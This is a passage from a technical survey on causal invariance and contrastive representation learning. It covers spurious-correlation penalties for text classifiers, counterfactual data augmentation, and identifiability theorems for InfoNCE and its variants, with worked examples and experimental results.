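- If the label causes the text, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, with or without confounding and selection.
- If the text causes the label and there may be confounding but no selection, f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the text causes the label and there may be selection but no confounding, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided the association is purely spurious. This means that, given the attribute, only the part of the text that it does not influence carries information about the label.

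Causal direction alone therefore doesn't determine which condition to use. If the text came first and the data have both confounding and selection, the theorem guarantees neither condition.

### Testing and training for invariance

A predictor can pass the test without being invariant. In the text-first case, suppose a predictor predicts a good rating when "excellent" is present in an ordinary review or absent from a horror review, and that this gives half the reviews in each genre a good rating. The predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, but changing the genre while keeping the word would reverse every prediction.

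Veitch and colleagues turned the conditions into a training penalty that measures how far the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z, either overall or separately for each label. They tested it with BERT on Amazon clothing reviews, using sentiment as the attribute to ignore. Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is a causal task, because the readers had seen the text. Predicting whether the product has the category tag "Clothing" is anticausal, because the type of product influences what people write.

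In training, sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time. When they agreed 80% of the time at test, ordinarily trained models did worse than chance on the causal task. The penalty that matched the causal structure made models more robust on both tasks, but somewhat less accurate on the training distribution. On the anticausal task, the wrong penalty, which required outright independence, made predictions *more* sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

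A perfectly invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and readers may find longer reviews more helpful. Length then helps predict helpfulness in every environment, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore length because it is an effect of sentiment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if the conditions on causal structure hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of the attribute occurs with more than one label. This result covers environments that have the same causal relations and overall label frequencies and differ only in confounding or selection.

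### Counterfactuals written by models

Human editing is expensive, so researchers have tried using models instead. Early attempts worked poorly. Kaushik and colleagues used four automatic methods to reverse the sentiment of reviews. BERT trained on the results was between 61.8% and 78.4% accurate on Amazon reviews, compared with 83.3% for human edits and 80.0% for the same number of unedited reviews. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal and had a language model make larger changes with more varied wording. In some settings, its texts worked better than human edits for training sentiment classifiers. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, since a freer rewrite is likely to change more of the relevant features. *PairCFR* (2024) instead keeps the human-edited pairs and adds contrastive learning.

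A language model can also rewrite a text to change the attribute but keep the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) considers this for clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier may learn to recognise the caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. If we had the notes that every caregiver would have written about every patient, style would carry no information about the diagnosis. Minimising the average error on those notes would then also minimise the worst-case error over all possible associations between caregiver and diagnosis.

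Reweighting the existing notes has the same aim and needs no new text, but it can require far more data. Suppose 1,000 notes are split evenly between two caregivers and evenly between two diagnoses, and only 20 notes pair a caregiver with the diagnosis they rarely see. To remove the correlation, each of these 20 notes needs a weight of 25, so together they make up half of the total weight.

Generating the missing notes requires knowing what else differs between caregivers. A caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure will usually record it, and a model that imitates those notes may invent readings for other patients. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients on medications and laboratory results. They assume that, given such records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. In the main clinical experiments, they took the numerical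 representation of a patient's earlier note and added the change seen in a similar patient whose discharge summary came from a different caregiver. This raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 in identifying clinical conditions in notes from other hospitals.

Feder and colleagues selected restaurant reviews for training so that mentioning food was correlated with the rating. They asked a language model to rewrite each review in the style of similar reviews that differed in whether they mentioned food. The last column shows accuracy after this correlation changed.

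| Training data | Original dataset | Changed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| reviews as they were | 85% | 64% |
| reweighted reviews | 84% | 68% |
| additional reviews from a language model, without matching | 80% | 62% |
| rewritten reviews, with matching | 84% | 75% |

Simply asking for more reviews made matters worse, so the benefit did not come from the language model alone.

Imperfect counterfactuals can still help. In simulations, Feder and colleagues deliberately corrupted the augmented examples, and reweighting became preferable to augmentation only when the corruption was strong. With real notes, nobody knows how strong the corruption is, but the researchers suggest a partial check: comparing the notes generated in a caregiver's style with that caregiver's real notes about similar patients.

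## What contrastive learning recovers: content separated from style

When a language model rewrites a clinical note in another caregiver's style, the two versions give the same information about the patient in different words. Contrastive learning trains on positive pairs like this without labels. If a program makes a pair by changing the colours of a photograph of a cow, the cow's shape is content, which both copies share, and its colour is style. Of the two causal explanations of why this training should recover the content, one assumes that content and style are independent, and the other allows content to influence style.

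### The contrastive loss

Both explanations concern a loss called InfoNCE, which SimCLR and many other methods use. A program makes two altered copies of each of K images, and an encoder turns the copies of image i into the representations zᵢ and zᵢ′. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / (exp(sim(zᵢ, z₁′)/τ) + … + exp(sim(zᵢ, z_K′)/τ)) ]

where sim is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer when it has to guess which of the K images a copy came from. If every image had the same representation, the fraction would be 1/K and the loss would be log K, or about 5.5 for 256 images. If the two copies of each image had identical representations, at right angles to those of all the other images, the loss at τ = 0.1 would be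 only about 0.01.

*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) studies this loss for representations of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. It shows that, as the number of comparison images grows, the loss minus a constant approaches the sum of two terms. The alignment term is lowest when the two copies in each pair have the same representation. The uniformity term is lowest when the representations are spread evenly over the sphere, which preserves as much information about the images as possible. In experiments, training on simple measures of alignment and uniformity worked as well as or better than contrastive learning.

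The two goals conflict when the dataset is finite. Perfect alignment would map all copies of an image to the same point on the sphere, and a finite number of points cannot cover the sphere evenly.

### Invariant prediction without labels

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, introduced a method called ReLIC, which they derived from a causal graph. Content C and style S are independent and together cause the image X. Content also causes the target Y of any later task, but style does not:

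C → X ← S,  C → Y

For telling dogs from giraffes, they count the parts of the animal as content, and the background, lighting and camera lens as style. In this graph, an intervention on style does not affect the mechanism that produces the target, so

P(Y | C, do(S := s)) is the same for every style s

A learner cannot use this condition directly, because it observes neither C nor S and does not know the later task. ReLIC therefore replaces each part with something available. A learned representation f(X) stands in for the content, and augmentations stand in for interventions on style. The target becomes a proxy label Yᴿ, which is the image's own number in the dataset. The condition is now

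P(Yᴿ | f(X), do(a)) is the same for every augmentation a

ReLIC adds a penalty to the contrastive loss for violations of this condition. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the probability distributions the model predicts differ between augmentations.

For example, suppose a batch contains three images and the first is the correct answer. Under one pair of augmentations the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and under another pair 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01. The contrastive loss is 0.22 in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct image. The divergence between the two probability distributions is about 0.17, so ReLIC also penalises the change in the image's estimated similarity to the other two.

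Mitrovic and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee that a representation will generalise. However, in Wang and Isola's limit, if perfect alignment and uniformity are both possible, minimising the contrastive loss already makes the copies' representations coincide, so the penalty is zero. The penalty can therefore change the result only when training falls short of this ideal, as it must with a finite dataset.

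### Individual images as the finest classes

Mitrovic and colleagues use the concept of a refinement to explain why learning to tell individual photographs apart should help with a later task such as telling cats from dogs. One task refines another if each of its classes lies entirely within one class of the other. For example, sorting cats and dogs by breed refines telling cats from dogs. Treating every image as its own class is the finest refinement possible, so it refines every task that assigns labels to those images.

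Their theorem states that if a representation is invariant for a refinement, it is also invariant for the coarser tasks. The proof follows from writing the prediction for the coarse task as

P(Y | f(X), do(s)) = sum over r of P(Y | Yᴿ = r) × P(Yᴿ = r | f(X), do(s))

By assumption, the first factor does not depend on style. The second does not either, because the representation is invariant for the refinement. The sum is therefore the same for every style.

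Suppose the dataset consists of two dogs and two cats, and under every style the model gives the dogs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and the cats 0.1 each. The probability of "dog" is then always 0.8. But an invariant probability of "dog" does not guarantee that the prediction for each animal is invariant, because a change of style could swap the two dogs' probabilities and leave their sum at 0.8.

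The theorem guarantees stability but not accuracy. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would satisfy the condition, so the useful information has to come from the contrastive loss. The theorem also excludes tasks that depend on style, such as deciding whether a photograph is dark when the augmentations change brightness.

It also doesn't explain why different images of the same class should have similar representations. Mitrovic and colleagues suggest that this happens because augmented copies of the images overlap. If a crop of one stingray photograph looks much like a crop of another, pulling each crop towards its original also pulls the two originals together. They prove a version of this argument that assumes enough images overlap. They also found that ReLIC's representations separated the ImageNet classes more clearly than SimCLR's.

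### ReLIC's results

Mitrovic and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then fitted a linear classifier to the fixed representation. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise and fog, at five levels of severity, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-C scores are scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. Lower is better in both columns.

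| Model | ImageNet-C: mean corruption error | ImageNet-R: error |
|---|---|---|
| supervised | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| SimCLR | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 76.4 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with BYOL's architecture | 70.8 | 76.2% |

BYOL is a non-contrastive method that uses a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. ReLIC improved on SimCLR by a wide margin and on BYOL by a small one. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it was only 1.0 percentage point more accurate than SimCLR and 0.5 points more accurate than BYOL, so most of its advantage over SimCLR was in robustness. This fits the causal explanation, but the researchers also tuned the small network on top of ReLIC's encoder, which may account for part of the difference.

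The comparison with supervised training is less favourable. On ImageNet-R, every self-supervised model had an error rate at least 12 percentage points higher than the supervised model's. The augmentations included crops, flips, blurring and colour changes, none of which turns a photograph into a painting. Performance on corrupted images did not closely follow the choice of augmentations. Although training varied both contrast and blur, ReLIC did much better than the supervised model on altered contrast (46.9 against 71, where lower is better) but worse on out-of-focus images (81.4 against 75).

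The researchers also added ReLIC's loss to an agent that learned to play 57 Atari video games. The agent exceeded the human benchmark on 51 games, compared with 49 when it used any of three other self-supervised losses and 34 when it used augmented images without such a loss. In 2022, *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* introduced a successor to ReLIC called ReLICv2. It was the first self-supervised method to outperform a standard supervised baseline on ImageNet across a wide range of ResNet networks, and its largest model reached 80.6% accuracy.

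### When content influences style

The assumption that content and style are independent is hard to defend for photographs. *On the Generalization and Causal Explanation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives the example of a fish, which makes a background of water likely. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, drop this assumption. Their structural causal model is

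c := f_c(u_c),  s := f_s(c, u_s),  x := f(c, s)

where u_c and u_s are independent noise terms. An augmentation is a soft intervention that replaces the mechanism for style with one that has an additional source of randomness, u_A:

do(s := f̃_s(c, u_s, u_A))

The noise terms u_c and u_s keep the values they had for the original image, so the augmented copy is a counterfactual.

Content may cause style but not the reverse, because an augmentation must be able to change style without changing content. Suppose c := u_c and s := c + u_s, and an image has c = 2 and s = 2.5, so u_s = 0.5. An augmentation that lowers the style by 1 produces a copy with s = 1.5 and c = 2, which has the same content as the original. If instead s := u_s and c := s + u_c, the same image has u_c = −0.5, and lowering the style to 1.5 also lowers c to 1. The image and its copy would then differ in c, so c would not meet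 the definition of content.

Contrastive learning places stricter requirements on image edits than supervised augmentation, which needs only the right distribution of edited images and labels. The contrastive loss also depends on which images are paired. If an editing program replaced a cow with another of the same breed, the distribution of images would stay the same, but the encoder would learn to ignore differences between individual cows.

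### Three theorems about content

The aim is to recover the content as a block. von Kügelgen and colleagues call the content block-identified if the learned representation ĉ satisfies

ĉ = h(c)

for some invertible function h. The representation then contains all the information about the content and is unaffected by changes in style alone. However, h may mix the individual content factors with one another. The theorems assume that:

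- the latent factors are continuous, and the function that turns them into an image is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines every factor
- the density of the latent factors is smooth and positive almost everywhere, which rules out combinations of content and style that can never occur
- each style factor has some chance of changing, alone or together with others, and the changes can reach every point in some small region around the original values
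- the number of content factors is known

The theorems do not require independent noise terms or any particular causal graph, as long as the augmentation leaves the content unchanged. They therefore also apply when a hidden common cause, such as the country in the cow example, links content and style.

There is one theorem for each of three ways of learning. A generative model block-identifies the content if it has the assumed structure and exactly reproduces the distribution of image pairs. An invertible encoder does so if the part of its output reserved for content is the same for both images in every pair. The last theorem is closest to common practice, because the encoder need not be invertible. It can be any smooth function g that maps images to points in a cube with one dimension per content factor, each coordinate lying between 0 and 1. The content is block-identified if g minimises

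average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the augmented copy of x and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. These two terms correspond to alignment and uniformity, so the theorem applies to InfoNCE in the limit of many comparison images.

### Why alignment and entropy are enough

In this example, an image has one content factor c and one style factor s, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The augmentation draws a new value of s. The table compares several encoders, each with a single output.

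| Output of the encoder | Mean squared difference between copies | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (c + s)/2 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| c² | 0 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| a constant | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |

The lowest loss is 0, and both encoders that reach it keep all of the content and none of the style. The general proof has three steps.

1. **A loss of zero is possible.** Some encoder recovers the true content, and a standard transformation based on cumulative probabilities can then make its outputs uniform over the cube. The uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, which is 0. Any other encoder with the lowest loss must therefore also give identical outputs for the two images in each pair and have uniformly distributed outputs.
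2. **The output cannot depend on style.** Suppose it changed with brightness for some image. Because the encoder is smooth, the output would rise or fall steadily over a small range of brightness. The augmentation has a positive probability of moving the brightness within that range, so some pairs would have different outputs, which contradicts the first step.
3. **No content is lost.** The output is now a smooth function of content alone, and it is uniformly distributed. A known mathematical result implies that such a function is invertible under the assumptions of the theorem.

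The last step depends on the encoder being smooth. An encoder could output 2c when c is below 0.5 and 2 − 2c when c is above it. Its outputs are uniform and do not depend on style, so its loss is 0, but it gives c = 0.2 and c = 0.8 the same output. The theorem excludes this encoder because its graph has a sharp corner at 0.5. A smooth function would have to flatten out before turning back, so its outputs would cluster near the turning point instead of being uniform. However, many neural networks are piecewise linear and can represent the corner exactly.

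The second step fails if the augmentation changes style only in restricted ways. Suppose the augmentation always brightens the object and the background by the same amount. The difference between their brightness levels stays the same, so an encoder can keep this difference without losing alignment. Similarly, if the augmentation rotates images only by multiples of 90 degrees, an encoder can keep the remainder after dividing the angle by 90.

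Von Kügelgen and colleagues also leave open whether the theorem extends to self-supervised methods such as BYOL, which prevent collapse through their architecture instead of by comparing images. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves a related result for methods that predict one latent state from earlier ones, including non-contrastive methods. The result assumes that the prediction errors follow a particular distribution, such as the normal.

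### A simulated test

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style factors, which a neural network turned into observations. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE and then used nonlinear regression to predict the true factors from its output. An R² of 1 means that the regression predicts the factors perfectly, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than predicting their average.

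| Chance that each style factor changes | Dependence between factors | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | also of style on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content almost perfectly in every case. The R² of 0.80 for style in the last row is consistent with this, because content that influences style also predicts it. If s := 2c + u, where c and u are independent and each have variance 1, content explains 4/5 of the variance of style, so a representation containing only content would predict style with an R² of 0.80.

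A representation can therefore be invariant to style and still predict it. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a fish can guess that the background is water, even if replacing the water would leave the representation unchanged. Testing whether an encoder ignores the background requires changing the background and comparing the outputs.

The R² of 0.37 in the third row has a different explanation. Correlated content factors take fewer dimensions to describe, so the encoder can use the spare capacity for style. An encoder with more outputs than there were content factors also encoded some style, because doing so increases the entropy. With too few outputs, the encoder learned only a mixture of the content factors.

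The assumption about the number of content factors therefore matters, since nobody knows this number for real photographs. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) proves that a learner can find the shared content without knowing this number if the training also rewards sharing as much information as possible between views. However, the optimisation is difficult, and the paper suggests tuning the number in practice.

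### Editing factors and editing images

Real augmentations change pixels instead of latent factors. To study the difference, von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-generated images whose latent factors are all known. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a cow, under a spotlight. The factors include the object's class, position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. Some factors influence others. For example, hares tend to match the colours of their surroundings, as some real hares do.

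The researchers produced positive pairs either by applying ordinary augmentations to the finished image or by changing the chosen factors and rendering the scene again. They trained an encoder with eight outputs, then used a linear classifier to predict the class and nonlinear regression to predict the other factors.

| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
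|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour distortion of the image | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| new hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| large crops of the image | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| small crops of the image | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| new positions in the scene | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
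| small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| new positions and hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

No augmentation changes the object's class, so class is content in every row and the encoder should always recover it. It did so whenever the researchers changed the scene itself. When they edited the images instead, the class score was only 0.42 with colour distortion and 0.28 with large crops, but 0.97 with both. With small crops alone it was 0.14, which is chance level for seven classes.

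For example, two crops of an image usually share a background colour, which is easy to detect and already distinguishes many images. The encoder can therefore reduce its loss considerably without recognising the object. Colour distortion removes this shortcut. The theorem describes an encoder that has reached the lowest possible loss, and such an encoder would have to encode the class as well. But real training can stop at a solution that relies on the easiest shared features.

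Image edits also introduce variation that the original scenes did not have. Each surface in Causal3DIdent has a single hue, whereas colour distortion changes colours in several ways at once. Whatever stays constant through these changes becomes additional content, which may leave less room in the representation for the class. Rotating an image to change only the object's orientation also moves the object to another part of the frame.

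von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that combining crops and colour distortion isolates class as the only content. Their results do not fully support this. The way they constructed the dataset implies that class alone explains about 28% of the variation in rotation, which matches the score of 0.28 they obtained when they changed the rotation in the scene. With large crops and colour distortion, the score for rotation was 0.74, so the encoder must have kept a lot of information about rotation beyond what class provides. The combination made class easy to read without removing everything else.

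The scores are poor partly because they were measured at the final layer. People often discard the last layers of a contrastive model and use an earlier one. In an earlier layer with 100 outputs, the class score was 0.71 for colour distortion and 0.43 for large crops. These scores are better than the final layer's but still far below the 1.00 that the encoder achieved when the scene was changed. Barlow Twins, a non-contrastive method, showed a similar pattern in its final layer, with class scores of 0.48 for colour distortion, 0.17 for large crops and 0.87 for the two together.

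### What block-identifiability leaves open

Even when the theorem applies exactly, it places few limits on how the representation stores the content. This matters because people usually test representations with linear classifiers, which need the relevant information in a simple form.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, studied contrastive learning with three latent coordinates that lie on a sphere. When all three could vary between the copies in a pair, linear regression on the representation recovered them with an R² of at least 0.99. When one coordinate was fixed within each pair, the R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways of generating the data, and to 0.72 for the other.

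Some loss of information is expected, because the theorem guarantees recovery of only the fixed coordinate, the content. But each coordinate accounts for a third of the total variance, so an encoder that stored the content linearly should have scored at least 0.33. The lower scores suggest that linear regression could not recover even the content. In the simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, where the number of outputs matched the number of content factors, linear regression recovered the content with an R² of at least 0.97. In the sphere experiment, the encoder had to spread a single content factor over a two-dimensional surface, which may have encouraged a more complicated arrangement. Encoders designed to reverse the known data-generating process scored at least 0.88, so architecture can compensate.

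The theorem also does not guarantee that the encoder separates the content factors from one another. In *Variance Fingerprints*, Smith (2026) gives the example of one encoder that outputs an object's horizontal and vertical position and another that outputs their sum and difference. Both outputs contain the same information, so any loss that depends only on the shared content as a whole can be equally low for both.

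Smith proposes augmentations that move each content factor slightly around a stable average. Each image has its own recorded augmentation strength, and the factors respond to it differently. Suppose the variances of the horizontal and vertical positions are eˢ and e²ˢ, where s is the strength. At s = 0 both variances are 1, and the sum and difference of the two positions are uncorrelated, just as the positions themselves are. At s = 1 the variances are about 2.7 and 7.4, and the sum and difference become correlated. A learner looking for coordinates that stay uncorrelated at every strength can therefore reject the sum and difference. Smith proves that this identifies the individual factors for normally distributed variation, up to their order, scale and offset. The image experiments used augmentations that targeted known factors, so the method requires some knowledge of what the factors are.

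### Augmentations define the content

The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, so it cannot show that the content is what a later task needs. Recolouring the digits in Colored MNIST makes shape the content, but by the same reasoning, replacing each digit with a random digit of the same colour would train the encoder to keep colour and discard shape.

The photographs of cows and camels show why this matters for robustness. Two crops of a cow in a pasture usually both contain grass, and ordinary colour distortion does not turn grass into sand. The landscape therefore counts as content under these augmentations, and an encoder that worked exactly as the theorem describes would preserve it. The contrastive loss also rewards encoding the landscape, because it helps tell photographs apart. A classifier trained on the representation with a few labels could then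 make the same mistake about a cow on a beach as one trained directly on the photographs.

This problem also affects ReLIC. Mitrovic and colleagues list the background as an example of style, but none of their augmentations replaces it. They acknowledge that choosing augmentations implicitly determines which aspects of the data count as style. ReLIC's penalty can make predictions more stable under the augmentations they used, but this is no direct reason to expect them to be stable when the background changes.

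If the target depends only on content and style can change in any way, a predictor based on content alone has the lowest worst-case risk, as in the result by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Contrastive learning can help provide such a predictor, but the assumption that the target depends only on content has to come from knowledge of the task. Some tasks also need style. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and Ericsson (2023) therefore keep style in separate parts of the representation, each invariant to all but one of the augmentations. They prove that this can identify both the content and the individual style factors, so the choice of what to discard can wait until the task is known.

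When researchers collect pairs from the world instead of generating them with a program, they don't choose what the paired items share. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that the invariance of content is then a hypothesis about the data that they have to justify in each case.

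## Learning from natural pairs, captions and masked inputs

Pairs collected from the world are worth this extra uncertainty because they can differ in ways that image editing imitates poorly. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi et al., 2026) gives lighting as an example. Brightness jitter, a common augmentation, multiplies every pixel in an image by the same factor. Suppose the sunlit side of a cow has a brightness of 60 and the shaded side 20. Jitter might change these values to 90 and 30, whereas a passing cloud might change them to 35 and 25. Jitter keeps the ratio at 3 to 1, so the ratio counts as content, even though it changes with the weather in real scenes.

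Several kinds of natural data can take the place of edited copies, and each draws the line between content and style differently.

| Two views | Usually shared | Usually varies |
|---|---|---|
| nearby video frames | the objects and their surroundings | position, pose, apparent size |
| two photographs of one person | the person's identity | expression, pose, lighting |
| an image and its caption | whatever the caption describes | visual details the caption omits, choice of words |
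| visible and hidden parts of one image | factors that affect both parts | local details such as fine texture |

Natural data do not automatically vary the factor that a model should ignore. Neighbouring video frames of a cow in a pasture both contain grass, so the landscape remains part of the content, as it does with two crops of the same image. The caption "a cow" leaves out the grass, but "a cow in a meadow" includes it.

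### Views as steps between latent states

Theories of natural pairs describe the second view as the result of a random step from the first:

z ~ p(z),  z⁺ ~ p(z⁺ | z),  x := g(z),  x⁺ := g(z⁺)

Here z and z⁺ are the latent factors of the two views, and the same function g turns them into observations. The conditional distribution p(z⁺ | z) determines which factors change, and by how much. The theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues covers pairs whose content stays the same. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where every factor changes slightly.

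They assume that the latent states are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere and that

p(z⁺ | z) ∝ exp(κ z·z⁺)

This density depends only on the angle between the two states, so the noise is equal in all directions. A larger κ keeps the second view closer to the first. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many comparison images, an encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers all the latent factors up to a rotation or reflection of the sphere and a change of scale.

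The proof works because the frequency of a pair shows how far apart its two states are. If κ is 10, a second view 10° away from the first has about 127 times the density of one 60° away. The angles between the encoder's representations also define probabilities for pairs, and the loss is lowest when these match the true ones. To minimize the loss, the encoder therefore has to reproduce the angle between any two latent states, and only rotations and reflections preserve all the angles.

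This result is stronger than block-identifiability, which allows any invertible transformation of the content. A linear classifier can do as well with a rotated copy of the latent factors as with the factors themselves, but a rotation can still mix an object's position with its colour.

The way natural scenes change can help separate such factors. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between video frames. Most changes were small, with occasional large jumps. Suppose an object moves one unit directly to the right. The change is (1, 0) in the original coordinates and about (0.71, 0.71) in coordinates rotated by 45°. The squares of the two components add up to 1 in both cases, so a model based on a normal distribution gives both descriptions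 the same probability. The absolute values add up to 1 in the original coordinates and 1.41 in the rotated ones, so a model based on a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives the original coordinates a higher probability.

Klindt and colleagues prove that such sparse changes identify the individual factors up to their order and sign. The proof assumes that the factors change independently, but their measurements show that motion often affects both position and apparent size. Even so, the Laplace assumption helped when Zimmermann and colleagues trained encoders on the outlines of pedestrians in driving videos, using frames 0.05 seconds apart. The average correlation between learned and true factors was 77% with a loss based on the Laplace distribution and 58% with one based on the normal distribution.

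They also measured how much ordinary image augmentations hurt recovery of the true factors. On rendered scenes with ten known factors, linear regression recovered the factors with an R² of 0.97 when the pairs and the encoder matched the theory. Restricting the encoder's output to a sphere, as common contrastive methods do, reduced this to 0.66 because the true factors filled a box. Replacing the pairs with ordinary augmentations reduced it further, to 0.46. In this test, the mismatch in geometry lowered R² more than the augmentations did.

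### Factors that change by different amounts

Equal noise in all directions is a poor description of most augmentations. A tight crop can remove most of a scene, while a slight blur changes only its sharpness. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, therefore give each latent factor its own weight:

p(z⁺ | z) ∝ exp(−λ₁(z₁⁺ − z₁)² − … − λ_d(z_d⁺ − z_d)²)

A factor with a large weight changes little. Equal weights give the model of Zimmermann and colleagues, and a mixture of very large and very small weights approximates the division into content and style. Training with a modified loss, AnInfoNCE, estimates the weights together with the encoder. Rusak and colleagues prove that this recovers the latent factors up to rotations and reflections among factors with equal weights. Unequal noise therefore prevents factors with different weights from mixing.

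On digit images generated from ten factors with weights between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE recovered the factors with an R² of 0.997, compared with 0.774 for InfoNCE. On ImageNet, with ordinary augmentations, AnInfoNCE preserved more information about brightness, contrast and hue, but a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%.

Results on Causal3DIdent, the dataset of rendered objects described earlier, count against the explanation that style information interferes with the classifier. When the researchers changed the scene itself to create pairs, AnInfoNCE raised the R² for the latent factors from 0.24 to 0.94 and class accuracy stayed at 100%. Class accuracy fell, from 100% to 84%, only when they edited the finished images. Rusak and colleagues conclude that the edits are the main cause of the drop. When they augmented digit images, the distribution of the resulting latent changes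 did not match the assumed one and could even have two peaks.

The conflict disappeared on Causal3DIdent when they used one type of edit at a time. But on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, training with colour changes alone reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%. The theory therefore describes badly the combinations of edits that work well in practice. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that most theorems of this kind assume unlimited data and training that reaches the lowest possible loss.

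### One present, many futures

In natural pairs, p(z⁺ | z) can have two separate peaks, as when a car approaching a junction may turn left or right. The amount of noise can also depend on the image, because captions describe some images in more detail than others. Zhang and colleagues argue that such uncertainty causes models trained with standard losses to discard information, and propose an adaptive method, AdaSSL, to prevent this.

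Suppose a video clip shows one of ten equally common digits, and in the next clip the same digit moves left or right with equal probability. The usual similarity score has a single peak, so it cannot be high for both directions and low for the midpoint between them. If the encoder represents direction, the second clip's representation will often be far from the prediction. The encoder can avoid this error by leaving out direction and representing only the digit.

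AdaSSL adds a latent variable r that carries what the first view cannot predict, in this case the direction. Given the first clip and r, only one future remains. The model infers r from both clips during training, so it needs no labels for the change. However, r could then simply copy the whole second clip, and the encoder would have nothing left to learn. AdaSSL therefore adds a penalty on the information in r:

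loss = self-supervised loss for predicting x⁺ from (x, r) + β × penalty on r

The justification is an identity about mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(f(x); f(x⁺)) = I(f(x), r; f(x⁺)) − I(r; f(x⁺) | f(x))

For the digits, f(x) identifies the digit, which gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. Adding r also identifies the direction, which brings the total to about 4.3 bits, and the last term subtracts the 1 bit that came from r. One version of AdaSSL penalises r for differing from what can be predicted from the first view alone. Another penalises the number of non-zero entries in r, on the assumption that only a few factors change at once.

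Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on numerical data with a complicated p(z⁺ | z). They fitted a linear regression to the learned representation and tested it on latent factors from a different distribution. The R² was 0.04 for InfoNCE, 0.17 for AnInfoNCE and 0.63–0.66 for AdaSSL. A simpler method, which lets the noise level depend on the input but assumes a single peak, reached 0.55. Its results varied so much between the three runs that AdaSSL's advantage over it is uncertain.

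The next table shows results for images. The rendered scenes have known latent factors, and the researchers made "natural" pairs by swapping some factors between two scenes. For faces, they paired different photographs of the same celebrity and tested whether a linear classifier could recognise 40 facial attributes in people absent from training. The face results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

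| Training | Rendered scenes (R²) | Faces, weak augmentation | Faces, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, two copies of one image | 0.338 | 0.270 | 0.597 |
| InfoNCE, natural pairs | 0.818 | 0.547 | 0.578 |
| AdaSSL, natural pairs | 0.933 | 0.578 | 0.601 |

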